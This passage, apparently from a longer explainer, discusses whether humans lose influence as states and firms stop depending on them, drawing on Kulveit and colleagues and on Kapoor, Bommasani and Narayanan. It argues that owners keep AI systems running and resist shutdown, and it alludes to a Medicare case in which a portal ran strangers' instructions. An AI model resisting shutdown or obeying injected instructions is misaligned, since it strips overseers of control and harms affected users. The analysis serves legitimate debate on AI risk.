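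Oil-rich states are a rough test of the argument. Several tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, as the argument predicts. Norway is also oil-rich but remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their labour, so it has always depended on them in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

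*Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that the people who control AI systems already pursue instrumental goals on the systems' behalf. For ordinary commercial reasons, they protect a system against attack and termination, guard its parameters against theft and keep making it more capable. These goals overlap with much of Bostrom's list of what an intelligent agent would want for itself. A machine with no wish to survive may therefore still be hard to switch off, because its owner wants to keep it running.

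A machine's owner can fear a fine, even though the machine can't, so the law can still act on whoever has the motive. But an owner can also resist the law by hiring lawyers, funding political campaigns and threatening to move abroad.

### How quickly organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more hopeful that institutions can adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence.

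They think ability isn't the only thing that matters, partly because of what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof line by line, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for machines. No such check exists for whether a school system or a treaty is good, and people may disagree about it for decades. If the gap persists, states could need human judgement long after they have stopped needing human mathematicians.

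Kapoor and colleagues therefore urge institutional reform. They regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The Medicare case fits this view fairly well. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped, but so would a portal that didn't run instructions from strangers and an agency that answered its email faster.

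Kulveit and colleagues could accept a slow timetable, since their argument is about where the changes lead. A loss of influence that took 50 years could be as permanent as one that took five. The disagreement is over whether competitors will displace organisations that are slow to hand work over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that they will, but the pressure will be much weaker if most competitors are just as slow, or if customers and laws keep demanding human involvement.

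Time is also valuable on Kulveit and colleagues' account, because people have the most bargaining power while institutions still depend on them. Rules about taxation, ownership and human control would be easier to win now than after that dependence ends. But the organisations that have to write such rules move slowly. The EU postponed its first rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.
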